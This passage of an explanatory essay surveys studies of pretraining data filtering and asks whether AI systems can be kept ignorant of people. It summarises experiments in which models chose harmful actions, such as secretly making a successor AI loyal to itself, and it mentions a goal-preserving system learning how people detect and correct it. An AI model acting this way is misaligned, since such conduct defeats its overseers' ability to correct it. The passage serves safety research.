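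The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to assess each possible answer separately. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, while earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred.

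However, in a test of 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in a passage they were given. Similarly, a scientific assistant trained without information about people could still learn about them from its users' messages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge while trying to keep biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared filtering out whole documents with filtering out only the medical words and phrases within them.

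Rathi and Radford measured the effect by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, removing documents had the same effect as cutting computation about 30-fold, and removing individual tokens had the same effect as cutting it more than 7,000-fold. That model scored close to chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

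The filtered models could still recognise medical text almost as well as an unfiltered model, even though they understood little of it. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions, the version trained without medical tokens refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model. If the same held for knowledge about people, a filtered system might still recognise questions about them, which would help engineers who wanted to stop it from answering those questions.

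Two studies from November 2026 are less encouraging. *DETER* (2026) describes models trained on data filtered to remove medical text. The largest matched an unfiltered model at predicting medical articles after further training on only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Adding a training signal that pushed the model away from medical knowledge raised the amount needed to 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.010% of the pretraining data. This doesn't directly contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who tested whether models could answer questions about specific facts. A model may recover the ability to predict medical text sooner than the ability to answer such questions.

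*Under the Influence* (2026) reports that small models trained without the text supporting certain facts lost only 3.7 points of accuracy on those facts with web text and 3.2 points with Wikipedia. A filter can evidently remove the obvious sources of a fact without removing the model's ability to choose the right answer.

All four experiments removed a narrow subject and left the rest of the text in place, so none tested whether a model can be kept ignorant of people. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because the facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents. Knowledge of people is imprecise and spread throughout the text, since people with beliefs and intentions wrote almost every document, so a filter strict enough to remove it would remove most of the text.

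### What code and mathematics reveal about people

Developers might do better to choose text that contains little about people, such as code and mathematics, though even this material contains some. Programmers write comments to explain their intentions to colleagues, and software often includes messages that anticipate users' mistakes. Mathematical exercises mention people's ages, money and journeys, and forum discussions of competition problems show how people get confused and persuade one another.

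Language models can learn a surprising amount from such traces. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which could produce basic French after training on English documents, some of which contained an occasional French phrase. A model trained on code and mathematics might pick up some psychology in the same way, though French phrases are easier to recognise than hints about what people believe.

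A more direct test would measure a model's theory of mind, its ability to work out what someone else knows or wants. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) proposes comparing the performance of models trained on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe". This would show whether these words matter, but a model trained without them could still learn about beliefs from descriptions of what people do. Comparing a model trained only on code and mathematics with one trained on ordinary text would answer the question more directly.

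### Learners without human concepts

A powerful system that learned nothing from people might also lack the concepts it needs to understand what they want. In the discussion with Garrabrant and Shah, an audience member gave the example of asking an AI to put two strawberries on a plate. A system that had learned only physics might destroy other things in the process, because it could lack the countless unstated assumptions that people share.

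In their 2025 essay on experience, Silver and Sutton acknowledged that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. They also said that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer opportunities to step in. But they thought learning from experience could help with safety, because people could correct a badly chosen reward when its effects began to worry them, and the time physical experiments take would slow AI progress.

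Correcting the reward works only if people notice the problem while they can still fix it. Shah's concern about very intelligent systems applies here, because a system that acted to preserve its goals would have a reason to learn how people detect and correct mistakes. The slowness of experiments also offers little protection in mathematics or programming, where a system can practise entirely on computers.

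Experiments on language models suggest that human text can teach good behaviour as well as deception. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI in their training data. One model's data left out most discussion of AI. Two others were trained on extra documents, written by language models, that made up about 1% of their data. These documents showed AI systems in difficult situations, behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's. The team then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as one where an AI could secretly make its successor loyal to itself.

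| Training data | Bad choices, scenarios based on articles | Bad choices, scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The extra documents covered the situations in the article scenarios but not those in the textbook scenarios, and the model improved on both. However, choosing the better of two written answers is very different from behaving well in practice, and the experiment didn't measure how well the models understood people.

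O'Brien and colleagues point to a similar pattern in earlier work by two other teams, who found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour after safety training. This may be because a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can prevent a model from learning particular facts, but is a poor way to shape how it tends to behave.
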